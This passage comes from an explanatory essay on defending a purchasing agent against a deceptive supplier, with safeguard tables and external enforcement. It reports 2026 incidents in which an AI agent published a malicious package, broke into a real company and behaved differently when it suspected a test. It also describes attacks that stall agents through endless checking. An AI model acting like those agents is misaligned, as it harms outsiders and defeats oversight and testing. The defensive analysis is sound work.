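| Release payment only after inspecting the goods | An honest supplier waits for its money | Orison gets nothing for missing or defective goods |
| Use a login that works only for this order and has a spending limit | The order goes through normally | A thief can take only a limited amount |

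The first rule would have prevented much of the harm in the 2026 incidents. An agent that followed it would not have published Mythos 5's malicious package, whatever it believed about the internet. It might have lost points in a simulated exercise, but that is much less serious than breaking into a real company. Safety tests would also be more informative, because an agent would no longer act differently when it suspected it was being tested.

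Developers should enforce such rules outside the model where they can. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder to stay within the task worked much less well after a few turns. A spending limit in the payment system doesn't weaken like this. A working block on internet access would have protected outsiders even though the model thought the internet was fake.

If a check exposes a forgery, commanders following the American manual can ignore the deception, expose it, exploit it or eliminate it. Ignoring it can make sense because a public accusation would show the deceiver what to fix. Exploiting it means pretending to believe the lie, which would require the purchasing agent to deceive Orison in turn. These choices carry legal and commercial risks, so the agent should hold the payment, keep copies of the pages and let its owner decide.

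Cautious rules are weakest against a deceiver who only wants delay. None of the 41 defences that Wang and colleagues surveyed protects an agent's ability to finish its work. With ARGUS running, only 3.8% of attacks achieved their aim, but the agent completed just 34.1% of the user's tasks when under attack. If Brindle's offer expires on Friday, Orison may need only to plant enough contradictions to keep the agent checking until Saturday. The owner could set a deadline for the checks and a fallback, such as a small order from a supplier the company already uses. The fallback shouldn't depend on anything Orison could have written.
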